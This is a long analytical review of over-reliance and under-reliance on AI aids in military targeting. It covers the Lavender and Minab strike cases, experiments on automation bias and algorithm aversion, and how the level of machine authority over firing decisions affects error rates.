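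One officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours at half an hour each. The length of the list and the number of reviewers therefore largely determined how much checking was possible, whatever the officers thought of the software.

Under the threshold rule from the previous section, acting on every name at 90% accuracy makes sense only if killing a wrongly identified person is less than nine times as bad as sparing a real militant. That comparison leaves out the families and neighbours who die in the same strike. The policy also assumes that no better check was available. An air-defence crew may lose its ship by waiting a minute, but Abraham's sources said that the army often struck these men at home, where taking longer to check would usually have carried much less risk.

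The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account in a statement, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called the tool a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied that the tool was a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Later reporting is hard to reconcile with the first of these denials, that no such system exists. The same month, Bethan McKernan and Harry Davies of the *Guardian* described a recording of a 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit. The officer said the unit had used machine learning during the 2021 fighting in Gaza to find new Hamas squad commanders by their resemblance to known ones. But he also said that people made the decisions, and the talk predates the war, so it cannot confirm the 20-second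 reviews, which still rest on the testimony of Abraham's anonymous sources.

If they are right, the usual account of automation bias, in which a person gradually stops checking, does not fit very well, because commanders knew the approximate error rate and approved the short review anyway. Warning individual officers about automation bias would not have changed the policy, the workload or the number of names.

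### The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, though other counts differ. It was unclear at first whether AI played any part, and accounts of its role have changed as more people have talked to reporters.

The error began with an outdated record in a US target database. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2018, a soccer pitch and playground markings were visible from space, but the target record still described a military site.

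An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relies on a Los Angeles Times report. The analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the record. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

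The people preparing strikes therefore saw an ordinary military target. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites sources briefed on the preliminary findings, who said US Central Command (CENTCOM) drew up the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. But senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The warnings were part of the target-development platform itself, according to The New Arab.

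Two human checks might still have caught the mistake. The first, target vetting, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is optional under US doctrine, and The Decoder could not establish whether anyone had started it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The second check was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. Erfan (2026) says that cuts had reduced CENTCOM's team of these specialists from ten people to one and that no such specialist reviewed the site. That article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, is a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

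#### The dispute over AI's part

In March, sources told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. Sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that the compound would have been on a list the military had built over decades, and that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

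Bloomberg published a different account in September, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes it. In that account, military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility, the Maven Smart System then listed it among its recommended targets, and some CENTCOM personnel trusted those recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike, so headlines saying the Pentagon blames AI go too far.

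The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The March sources explain why the record was wrong, while the September sources explain why nobody caught the error in time. The claim of over-reliance is about the failure to catch it. The accounts do disagree about whether AI helped select this target. Bloomberg's version deserves somewhat more weight on that point because its sources, though all anonymous, were involved in the review and spoke after months of investigation. Even without Maven, the military would quite possibly have struck the school, because the site was already on file as a target and reviewers who did not compare old and new images had little reason to doubt the record.

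Maven's main effect may have been to speed up targeting. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, but that pace requires either many reviewers or very quick reviews.

One detail in Erfan's summary is especially useful to designers. Some personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. Maven's maker, Palantir, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. If both statements are accurate, people were relying on a safeguard that the system did not have. Lee and See would call this a failure of specificity, because trust in Maven's ability to assemble a list had spread to the truth of the records on it. It is also an error of omission. (Palantir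 has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.)

CNN's reporting suggests under-reliance as well. If the platform warned that the record was out of date and commanders went ahead anyway, they rejected correct machine output. So at Minab people may have trusted the software's recommendation too much and its warning too little, perhaps because heeding the warning would have delayed the campaign. They would have a better excuse if the alerts appeared on a large share of the Iranian targets, because the alerts would then have done little to distinguish the dangerous records from the merely old ones. The published accounts do not give that share.

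The claim that investigators found over-reliance on AI still depends on leaks, because no release of their report had come to light by early December. A general from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial version in April. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a partisan outlet's account of Bloomberg's October reporting, says the report had been almost finished for months and that officials planned to hold it until after the 3 November elections. EconoTimes described it as still unpublished on 23 October.

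### A Chinese ship and Maven's early years

Two other cases from this autumn's news are worth knowing about, though the public record on both is thin.

In September, CNN reported that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the Iran war. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a claim by four anonymous sources that an intelligence report had wrongly identified the cargo as components related to nuclear weapons. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, and officials found the error shortly before the operation, when aircraft were already in the air.

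Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias, which may be right, but the evidence cannot establish it. Keating acknowledges that nobody has reported how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error came to light. The chatbot may have invented the finding, or it may have accurately summarised a bad source. It is also unclear whether the commanders who received the report knew that AI had helped to write it. If they did not, they could not adjust their reliance on it, and the relevant design choice would be whether an intelligence report shows where each claim comes from. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data comes from.

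The other case dates from Maven's first years. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a strike in Syria in October 2019 during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that the people inside were farm labourers on their way home; two of them died. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm. On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not show whether the people in it were hostile.

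Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI had already made targeting there safer, but it is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted earlier restrictions on strikes. Strikes had already surged by the time Maven arrived, and more strikes under looser rules could kill more civilians with or without new software.

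A stronger analysis would compare civilian deaths per strike with and without Maven, under the same rules and in similar places, but the data needed are classified. Even that comparison would measure the effect of the whole system. It could not show whether operators had relied on Maven too much, since harm could also rise because the software led them to more targets or because commanders accepted greater risk.

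### Failure paths and missing denominators

One accident is enough to prove that a particular path to failure exists. The Navy learned from a single airliner shootdown that a range gate could stay behind when an aircraft moved on, and the Army learned from the loss of a single F/A-18 that "ready" could mean "fire". Designers can repair such faults without knowing how often they occur.

Judging whether operators in general rely too much on machines requires knowing what share of wrong outputs they accept, and incidents supply only the numerator. Two air-defence forces might each shoot down five friendly aircraft because of wrong labels and have accident reports that look identical. If the first force received ten wrong labels, its over-reliance rate is 50%. If the second received 1,000 and rejected 995, its rate is 0.5%. The Patriot inquiries give the number of sorties, but not the number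 of wrong labels that crews correctly rejected.

The sample is also lopsided, because wrongly rejected nominations rarely come to light. Some correct rejections become famous, such as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 not to pass on a false warning of an American missile attack, but most probably go unrecorded. A designer who learned only from disasters would conclude that operators should trust machines less, and would have little idea how many correct warnings those operators might then reject.

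Air Force Times cites Pentagon test data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are probably out of date. They also measure the software and the analysts separately, so they don't show what an analyst does when Maven's answer contradicts their own.

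## Whether military users trust machines too much or too little in experiments

Experiments can measure how often people trust machines too much or too little, which accident reports don't show. Several recent experiments asked civilians, cadets and serving personnel to make military decisions. Participants were generally reluctant to follow the machine, which is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the Patriot crews in 2003 or the reported use of Lavender. The conflict comes partly from how the researchers scored the answers and partly from differences between a short test and a war.

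### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. The two militaries' aircraft differed in wing taper and in the shape of the wing tips and tail. Participants practised on five aircraft with feedback, then judged ten more under time pressure, with parts of each aircraft hidden.

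In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid it, people who knew a little to overrate it, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They scored participants' AI background from quiz questions, programming experience, use of AI products and general exposure to AI. The results roughly matched the prediction. People with the least background switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% among people with the most.

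This curve counts every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so it doesn't measure automation bias alone, although it is often described that way. The drop from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people were better at spotting bad advice, or just more stubborn about all advice. An appendix has better evidence. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that fixed a mistake rather than creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. That suggests better judgement, although it leaves out everyone who kept their first answer.

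The switches at the peak also may not show over-reliance. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by taking advice, and has good reason to take it from an aid that has supposedly been tested at length. Participants seem to have reasoned this way, since those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

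### The same test at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a visual guide.

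The paper concludes that cadets are less prone than civilians to automation bias (switching to wrong AI advice) but just as prone to algorithm aversion (failing to follow correct AI advice). The first finding holds up fairly well, but the second probably results from how the researchers counted.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
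| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all those rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate over-reliance in both groups. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, and nobody could make this error in those. A statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, so the error is about twice as common as the headline figures suggest, but cadets still made it less than half as often. (The cadets' figure rests on only 20 errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.)

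Even the model's over-reliance figures are probably too low by the definition used earlier, which counts only wrong advice that contradicted the person. The model seems to include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the aid and so could not switch to its answer. Without those rounds, the over-reliance rates would be roughly 11% for cadets and 35% for civilians, if first answers were about as accurate as in practice.

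The aversion figures have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for AI advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals of 516 and 1,592 are about the number expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice. The paper does not make clear whether they counted participants as rejecting correct advice when those participants answered correctly, received the same answer from the aid and kept it.

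Many such cases probably did count, because the reported figure for aversion, 44%, is too high otherwise. Right advice can contradict only a wrong first answer. If participants had guessed every time, half of their first answers would have been wrong and half of the advice right, so they could have rejected right advice that contradicted them in at most about 25% of rounds. For cadets, whose practice scores were much better than guessing, the maximum would be about 12%.

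So the study does not establish that cadets reject good advice as often as civilians do, or that either group errs more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. The two groups' real under-reliance rates could be quite different. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the system.

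#### What might explain the cadets' lower error rate

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI training helped, but note that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. Someone who can see that the wing tips are wrong for a friendly aircraft can reject a "friendly" label without any special attitude to AI. A gap between the groups remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably doesn't remove the whole effect of skill.

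The comparison is also difficult because the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had seen chatbots make plausible mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on technology. But even if people's ability to do the task stayed the same, their readiness to believe an AI could have changed. The cadets were also volunteers, 45% of those invited, and the civilians came from nine countries. American civilian students tested in 2025 would have been a much better comparison group.

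One of the more interesting results concerns the description of the aid. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when they read that the aid had been extensively tested and 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The young civilians barely distinguished between the two, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary statistics put overall switching about twice as high in both groups, without explaining why, so the contrast is more dependable than the exact rates.)

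Paying attention to test history is a good habit in an officer, but in this experiment the researchers had set both the well-tested aid and the other one to be right half the time. The cadets adjusted to a claim about reliability rather than to actual reliability, so an exaggerated claim would presumably have influenced them too.

Cadets switched at almost the same rate whether the advice came from an AI (6.5%) or a human analyst (6.1%). Algorithm aversion in the strict sense, rejecting advice because an algorithm gave it, should have produced a lower rate for the AI. The cadets showed no sign of it in this comparison, which avoids the counting problem.

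### Approving strikes on a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, found that Israeli military personnel treated intelligence from an AI decision aid differently from intelligence from human analysts. Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI aid used in military targeting. In two experiments with a total of 2,015 participants, they compared the decisions people made about strikes when given intelligence from each source.

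*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises experimental results in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The difference was especially clear when the expected harm to civilians was high. The researchers call this algorithm aversion and report no evidence of automation bias.

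The experiments didn't define a correct decision for the strikes, so lower approval wasn't obviously a mistake. Someone who rejects a strike on a wrongly identified house makes the right decision, even if the reason is a vague dislike of computers.

A careful officer following the threshold rule would also produce this pattern. Suppose the officer believes that nominations from human analysts are right 92% of the time and those from the machine 88%. If a wrong strike is four times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 80% and the officer approves both. If more civilians are at risk and a wrong strike is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90% and the officer approves only the human analysts' nominations. Whether this is an error depends on whether the 88% is correct, which cannot be judged from an experiment without accuracy figures.

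The finding of no automation bias also needs careful interpretation, because people can defer less to a machine than to a colleague and still defer far too much. According to University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the project's main question was whether decision-makers would defer more to AI-generated intelligence or rely more on human assessments. If, hypothetically, participants approved 90% of bad nominations from analysts and 80% of bad nominations from the AI tool, the comparison would show aversion to the machine even though participants approved most of its bad nominations.

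The study does show, with a far larger military sample than the West Point one, that personnel don't automatically trust a target nomination more because it comes from a machine. Many legal and ethical arguments about AI targeting rest on the assumption that they do. Shereshevsky complains, with some justification, that people have repeated this assumption until it sounds like an established fact.

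#### Adding an explanation

Participants also saw versions with more information about the basis for the nomination. According to Shereshevsky, the extra detail eliminated the gap between the two sources. The paper's abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, makes the weaker claim that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

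It makes sense that a nomination's source matters less when officers can see the intelligence behind it, because they have less need to guess whether a machine or an analyst is more trustworthy. But a smaller gap between responses to the two sources does not show that decisions improved. The explanation might have helped participants recognise sound nominations, or it might have made weak ones seem convincing. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by including some nominations that the displayed evidence clearly contradicts.

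A reader commenting under Schneier's post reports that the second experiment displayed three pieces of source data with each strike scenario. This suggests that the effect of explanation was estimated by comparing two separate experiments, whose participants may have differed in other ways. The reader also reports that approval was higher among people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. Vengefulness has no bearing on whether a target is correctly identified, so this is another reason not to treat approval as a measure of good judgement.

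### Ignoring labels in an Australian simulation

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment that did define correct answers. In it, 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon guarding colleagues 500 metres away. In each 20-second clip, someone carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached or walked past the colleagues. Participants were allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels like those object-recognition software produces, some had wrong labels and some had none.

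The labels had no statistically significant effect on how often participants decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage for a second group. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no detectable effect. The second group had only 27 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Participants could have benefited from help. When the person in the first set of clips wore military clothing and the label on screen was wrong, participants usually shot if the person was carrying an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle. The estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 94% with the rifle to 32% with the camera in clear footage, and from 87% to 20% in blurred footage.

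This contradicts the paper's statement that participants tended to hesitate before firing. That statement is based on accuracy figures of 96.1% for withholding fire and 68.9% for shooting in the clear footage. If those were success rates for harmless and armed people, overall accuracy would have been about 83%, since weapons appeared in half the clips. The figures match the reported overall accuracy of 77.6% if they instead mean that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were correct. On that reading, the participants were too quick to shoot.

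Participants apparently gave the labels little weight, for several reasons. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the briefing had told participants the labels could be wrong. Many reported that they stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake. Some found the clips slow, which gave them plenty of time to look for themselves.

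Dobos and colleagues suggest that under-reliance on AI may be a persistent problem in its own right. They may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it because the labels were wrong as often as they were right, and it is reasonable to ignore such an aid. If the labels had been right 95% of the time, ignoring them would have been a serious failure, especially in the camera clips. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues themselves recommend 80% reliability for future tests.

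Participants' reports of how the labels affected them also differed from their actual decisions. With the blurred footage, participants reported a negative effect on their decision in 45% of responses after clips with wrong labels, and a positive effect in 38% of responses after clips with correct labels. Yet the labels had no measurable influence on the decisions in either direction.

### How the field cases differ

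None of these experiments gave people much chance to become complacent. The aircraft test took cadets a median of 12 minutes. Its advice, like the Australian labels, was right about half the time. Operators in the field may use a system for months and rarely see it fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People probably make opposite mistakes with a machine that is right 50% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time, so a test with the first cannot predict how they will behave with the second.

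It also matters whether a person can check the advice. The Australian trainees could look at the object in someone's hand, and the cadets could compare a wing with a guide. By the officers' account, a sceptical officer using Lavender would have had to search for a reason to reject its advice, and so would one at Minab. The Israeli experiment partly fits this, since participants cared less about the source once they could see more of the evidence.

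High stakes can make people more or less cautious about relying on a machine. Personnel in *Black Box Warfare* became warier of the machine when more civilians were at risk, but a Patriot crew that thinks a missile is heading for it has a strong reason to act on a doubtful label. People can be cautious about civilian harm only if they know to expect it, and a target record that omits a school removes the information that made participants in the experiment hesitate. This may be the most important difference between that experiment and Minab, where the same error made the target wrong and the strike look safe.

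The two settings also differ in time and workload. Participants in the Australian study only had to watch one clip. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a warning from critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify its output. An officer with hundreds of nominations to clear may distrust all of them and still approve most. None of these experiments measured how such a workload affects reluctance. This would be fairly easy to test by giving two groups the same nominations but different numbers of cases per hour.

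In the field, people also work under orders. Participants in these studies were free to reject any advice, while the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust their system. Citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues argue that early accounts of people reviewing Lavender's output in seconds were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. That would contradict part of what Abraham's sources said, but whichever account is right, an experiment on individual bias would miss the commanders' influence. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying that influence with teams that work under set procedures.

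Finally, a reluctant officer can still approve many more strikes if the machine supplies many more targets. Shereshevsky considers this a deeper risk than automation bias, and compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. Suppose officers approve 90% of the analysts' nominations but only 60% of the machine's. They would approve 90 strikes a year in the first case and 10,950 in the second. If 5% of the approved strikes in each case hit the wrong target, wrong strikes would rise from about 5 a year to almost 550, even though officers rejected a much larger share of the machine's nominations.

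## Which steps the machine performs and which need human approval

Designers and commanders decide which parts of the work the software does and whether, at each step, it offers help, waits for approval or acts alone. These decisions affect how many machine nominations an officer must judge in a day. They also affect both over-reliance and under-reliance, because they determine what an operator sees before deciding and what happens if the operator does nothing.

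### Four stages and a scale of authority

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out the standard scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It divides a task into four stages, and a designer can automate each one to a different extent. Here is how the stages apply to track 27, the unidentified aircraft heading for an air base:

| Stage | With little automation | With much automation |
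|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Sensor operators watch radar echoes and start tracks by hand | Software starts, fuses and updates the tracks |
| Information analysis | The air picture manager compares speed, route and transponder replies | Software labels the track and ranks it as a threat |
| Decision selection | The fire control operator decides whether to engage and with which missile unit | Software chooses the engagement and the unit |
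| Action implementation | A unit's operator aims and fires | The system fires |

An older scale, which Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978, grades how much authority the machine has. For the decision to fire at track 27, its ten levels would run roughly as follows:

1. The machine gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the operator approves.
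6. It carries out its recommendation unless the operator vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then tells the operator.
8. It acts, and tells the operator only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own rules determine whether it tells the operator.
10. It acts with no reference to the operator at all.

The degree of automation combines how many stages the machine covers with how much authority it has in each. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, a fielded US Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles. THAAD has fairly high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the fourth, so a person controls the launch. For dangerous decisions, the paper instead recommends high automation in the first two stages but only moderate automation in the third.

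The boundary between analysis and decision is blurry in air defence. Labelling an aircraft "hostile" is formally analysis, but if the crew has standing orders to engage hostile aircraft, the label nearly settles whether they engage. A designer who automates the labelling could therefore automate most of the decision, even if a human still chooses the weapon.

### Consent, exception and the veto window

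Under management by consent (level 5), the machine acts only after a person approves. Under management by exception (level 6), it acts unless a person stops it in time. If the operator is busy or undecided, the machine therefore fires at level 6 but not at level 5.

The Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the computer launches unless the operator rejects its decision. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that operators had about 15 seconds to reject a launch in automatic mode. Patriot batteries close to one another could make false targets appear on each other's screens. Cummings and colleagues judge 15 seconds too short to identify a false target or to find out by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

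For example, suppose an operator needs 3 seconds to notice an alert, 5 to read it, 30 to get an answer from the civil air traffic controllers and 2 to press the veto, for a total of 40 seconds. If the veto window is 15 seconds, the operator has no time to hear from the controllers and must decide from what is already on the screen, which is mostly the same data the machine used. If two alerts arrive together and the operator handles them one after the other, even a 40-second window is only long enough for the first.

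The threshold rule for acting on a label shows which arrangement does less harm when time is short. As before, $p$ is the probability that the aircraft is hostile, $C_F$ is the cost of a false engagement and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. Let $q$ be the probability that the operator completes a check in time, and suppose that a completed check always gives the right answer. If time runs out, exception fires and consent does not, so the expected losses are

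$$L_{\text{exception}} = (1-q)(1-p)C_F, \qquad L_{\text{consent}} = (1-q)\,p\,C_M.$$

The exception arrangement does less harm when $p$ is above $C_F/(C_F+C_M)$, which is also the threshold for firing without a check. Lengthening the window raises $q$ and reduces both losses. If the operator can always finish the check, the two arrangements are equally good.

Suppose each kind of mistake loses 100 points and the operator finishes only a quarter of the checks. In the earlier example, a "hostile" label was right 89% of the time during a raid, but only 28% of the time when few tracks were hostile. During the raid, exception mode loses an average of about 8 points per label and consent mode about 67. When few tracks are hostile, exception mode loses 54 and consent mode 21. A crew that leaves the system in exception mode after the raid therefore puts friendly aircraft at greater risk.

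The formula favors consent by assuming that operators withhold approval until they have finished checking. If they approve sooner, the system fires the same shots under consent as under exception, and the approval button adds only an appearance of control. How readily people accept a machine's choice therefore matters at least as much as whether the procedure requires their approval.

### When an aid recommends instead of informing

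Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007, described in Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo) tested this in a simulated "sensor-to-shooter" task, which covers the steps from detecting a target to attacking it. Participants saw a map of enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters, with a task window and a communications window. They had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it.

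The researchers compared four forms of aid. One only organised information, while the other three recommended a decision with increasing firmness. The aid's advice was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

| Form of aid | What it showed | Accuracy when the aid was right | Accuracy when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with details such as distances | Smallest improvement | No significant loss |
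| Low decision automation | Every pairing, in order of priority | Larger improvement | Sharp drop |
| Medium decision automation | The three best pairings | Larger still | Sharp drop |
| High decision automation | The single best pairing | Largest improvement | Sharp drop |

Correct recommendations also made decisions significantly faster, which is a large part of their appeal in this kind of work.

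The drop was larger with the aid that was right 80% of the time than with the one that was right 60% of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of decision automation, in which people who rarely see wrong advice are more likely to follow it uncritically.

In all four conditions, participants made the final selection. The recommendations correspond to levels 3 and 4 of the authority scale at most, below even management by consent. Accuracy still fell sharply when the advice was wrong, so leaving the final choice to a person did not protect against bad recommendations.

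Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo offer two explanations. One is that people using the information aid still had to judge each option themselves and could see the raw data. The other is that people who receive a recommendation may stop looking for alternatives.

Their advice to set decision automation at a "moderate" level fits the results less well. The aid that showed the three best options helped less than the one that showed a single choice, yet accuracy still dropped sharply when it was wrong. Even a ranked list of every option had this effect, so the larger change comes when the software starts ranking the options at all. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a designer who replaces one recommendation with a shortlist of three gives up some of the benefit and removes little of the danger.

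#### The trade-off in average accuracy

Whether recommending is worth it depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose that a recommendation raises accuracy by $g$ percentage points over an information display when the aid is right, and lowers it by $l$ points when the aid is wrong. With reliability $r$, the recommendation improves average accuracy if

$$rg > (1-r)l, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{l}{g} < \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

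The loss can be at most 1.5 times the gain at 60% reliability, four times at 80%, and about 32 times at 97%. A very reliable aid can therefore improve the average even if its users follow nearly all of its mistakes. But the average counts every error equally, so it can hide a few mistaken engagements that matter more than many small improvements.

#### Wrong status information and wrong recommendations

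Crocoll and Coury (1990) found a similar difference in an earlier air-defence experiment. Participants identified and engaged targets using an imperfect aid that gave either status information about a target or a recommendation about its identity. Wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong status information, which participants still had to interpret.

Errors in the early stages can still do harm. The range gate on USS *Vincennes* and the outdated target record for the school in Minab both fed wrong information into human decisions. People can resist wrong information only if they have something to compare it with. A fused air picture that hides disagreement between two radars removes that comparison, even though it makes no recommendation. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo's case for high automation in the first two stages is therefore strongest when the software is very reliable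 and the operator can still access the raw data.

### The evidence from 18 experiments

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, including those by Rovira and colleagues and by Crocoll and Coury. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if results always improve with more automation, −1 if they always get worse, and around zero if there is no consistent pattern.

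More automation was associated with better routine performance (+0.51) and somewhat lower reported workload (−0.24). It was also associated with worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34) and poorer situation awareness (−0.29), the understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

The pattern was much stronger in six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, with figures of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This supports treating the step from analysis to decision as the critical boundary. However, the −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because it appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both by the same research group.

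The breakdown figures also come from a different kind of failure, in which the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. Rovira and colleagues studied aids that kept running but gave bad advice, which is harder to notice. The meta-analysis counted accepting wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness. Of the eleven experiments that measured situation awareness, five found that it got worse with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it improved.

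The evidence is fairly good for the general trade-off but weak for any particular system. Rankings do not show how large an effect is, and most participants were students. The results also did not support a simple rule that medium automation is best, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

Jamieson and Skraaning call the criteria for choosing the 18 studies reasonable, but they doubt more broadly that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. This objection has some force for a command post, which has several operators, radio links and standing orders. But it is a stronger argument against precise predictions than against caution, because if nobody can predict how a crew will respond to a wrong recommendation, the designer cannot count on the crew to catch it.

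### The argument against high automation when time is short

Time pressure is the usual reason for giving a machine more authority, but Cummings and colleagues explain why it is also a reason for caution. Highly automated systems can be brittle, meaning they fail in situations their designers did not foresee, and these are common in war. Operators who have been supervising such a system may have lost track of what is happening and some of their manual skill. They then need time to diagnose the fault and take over, but have very little.

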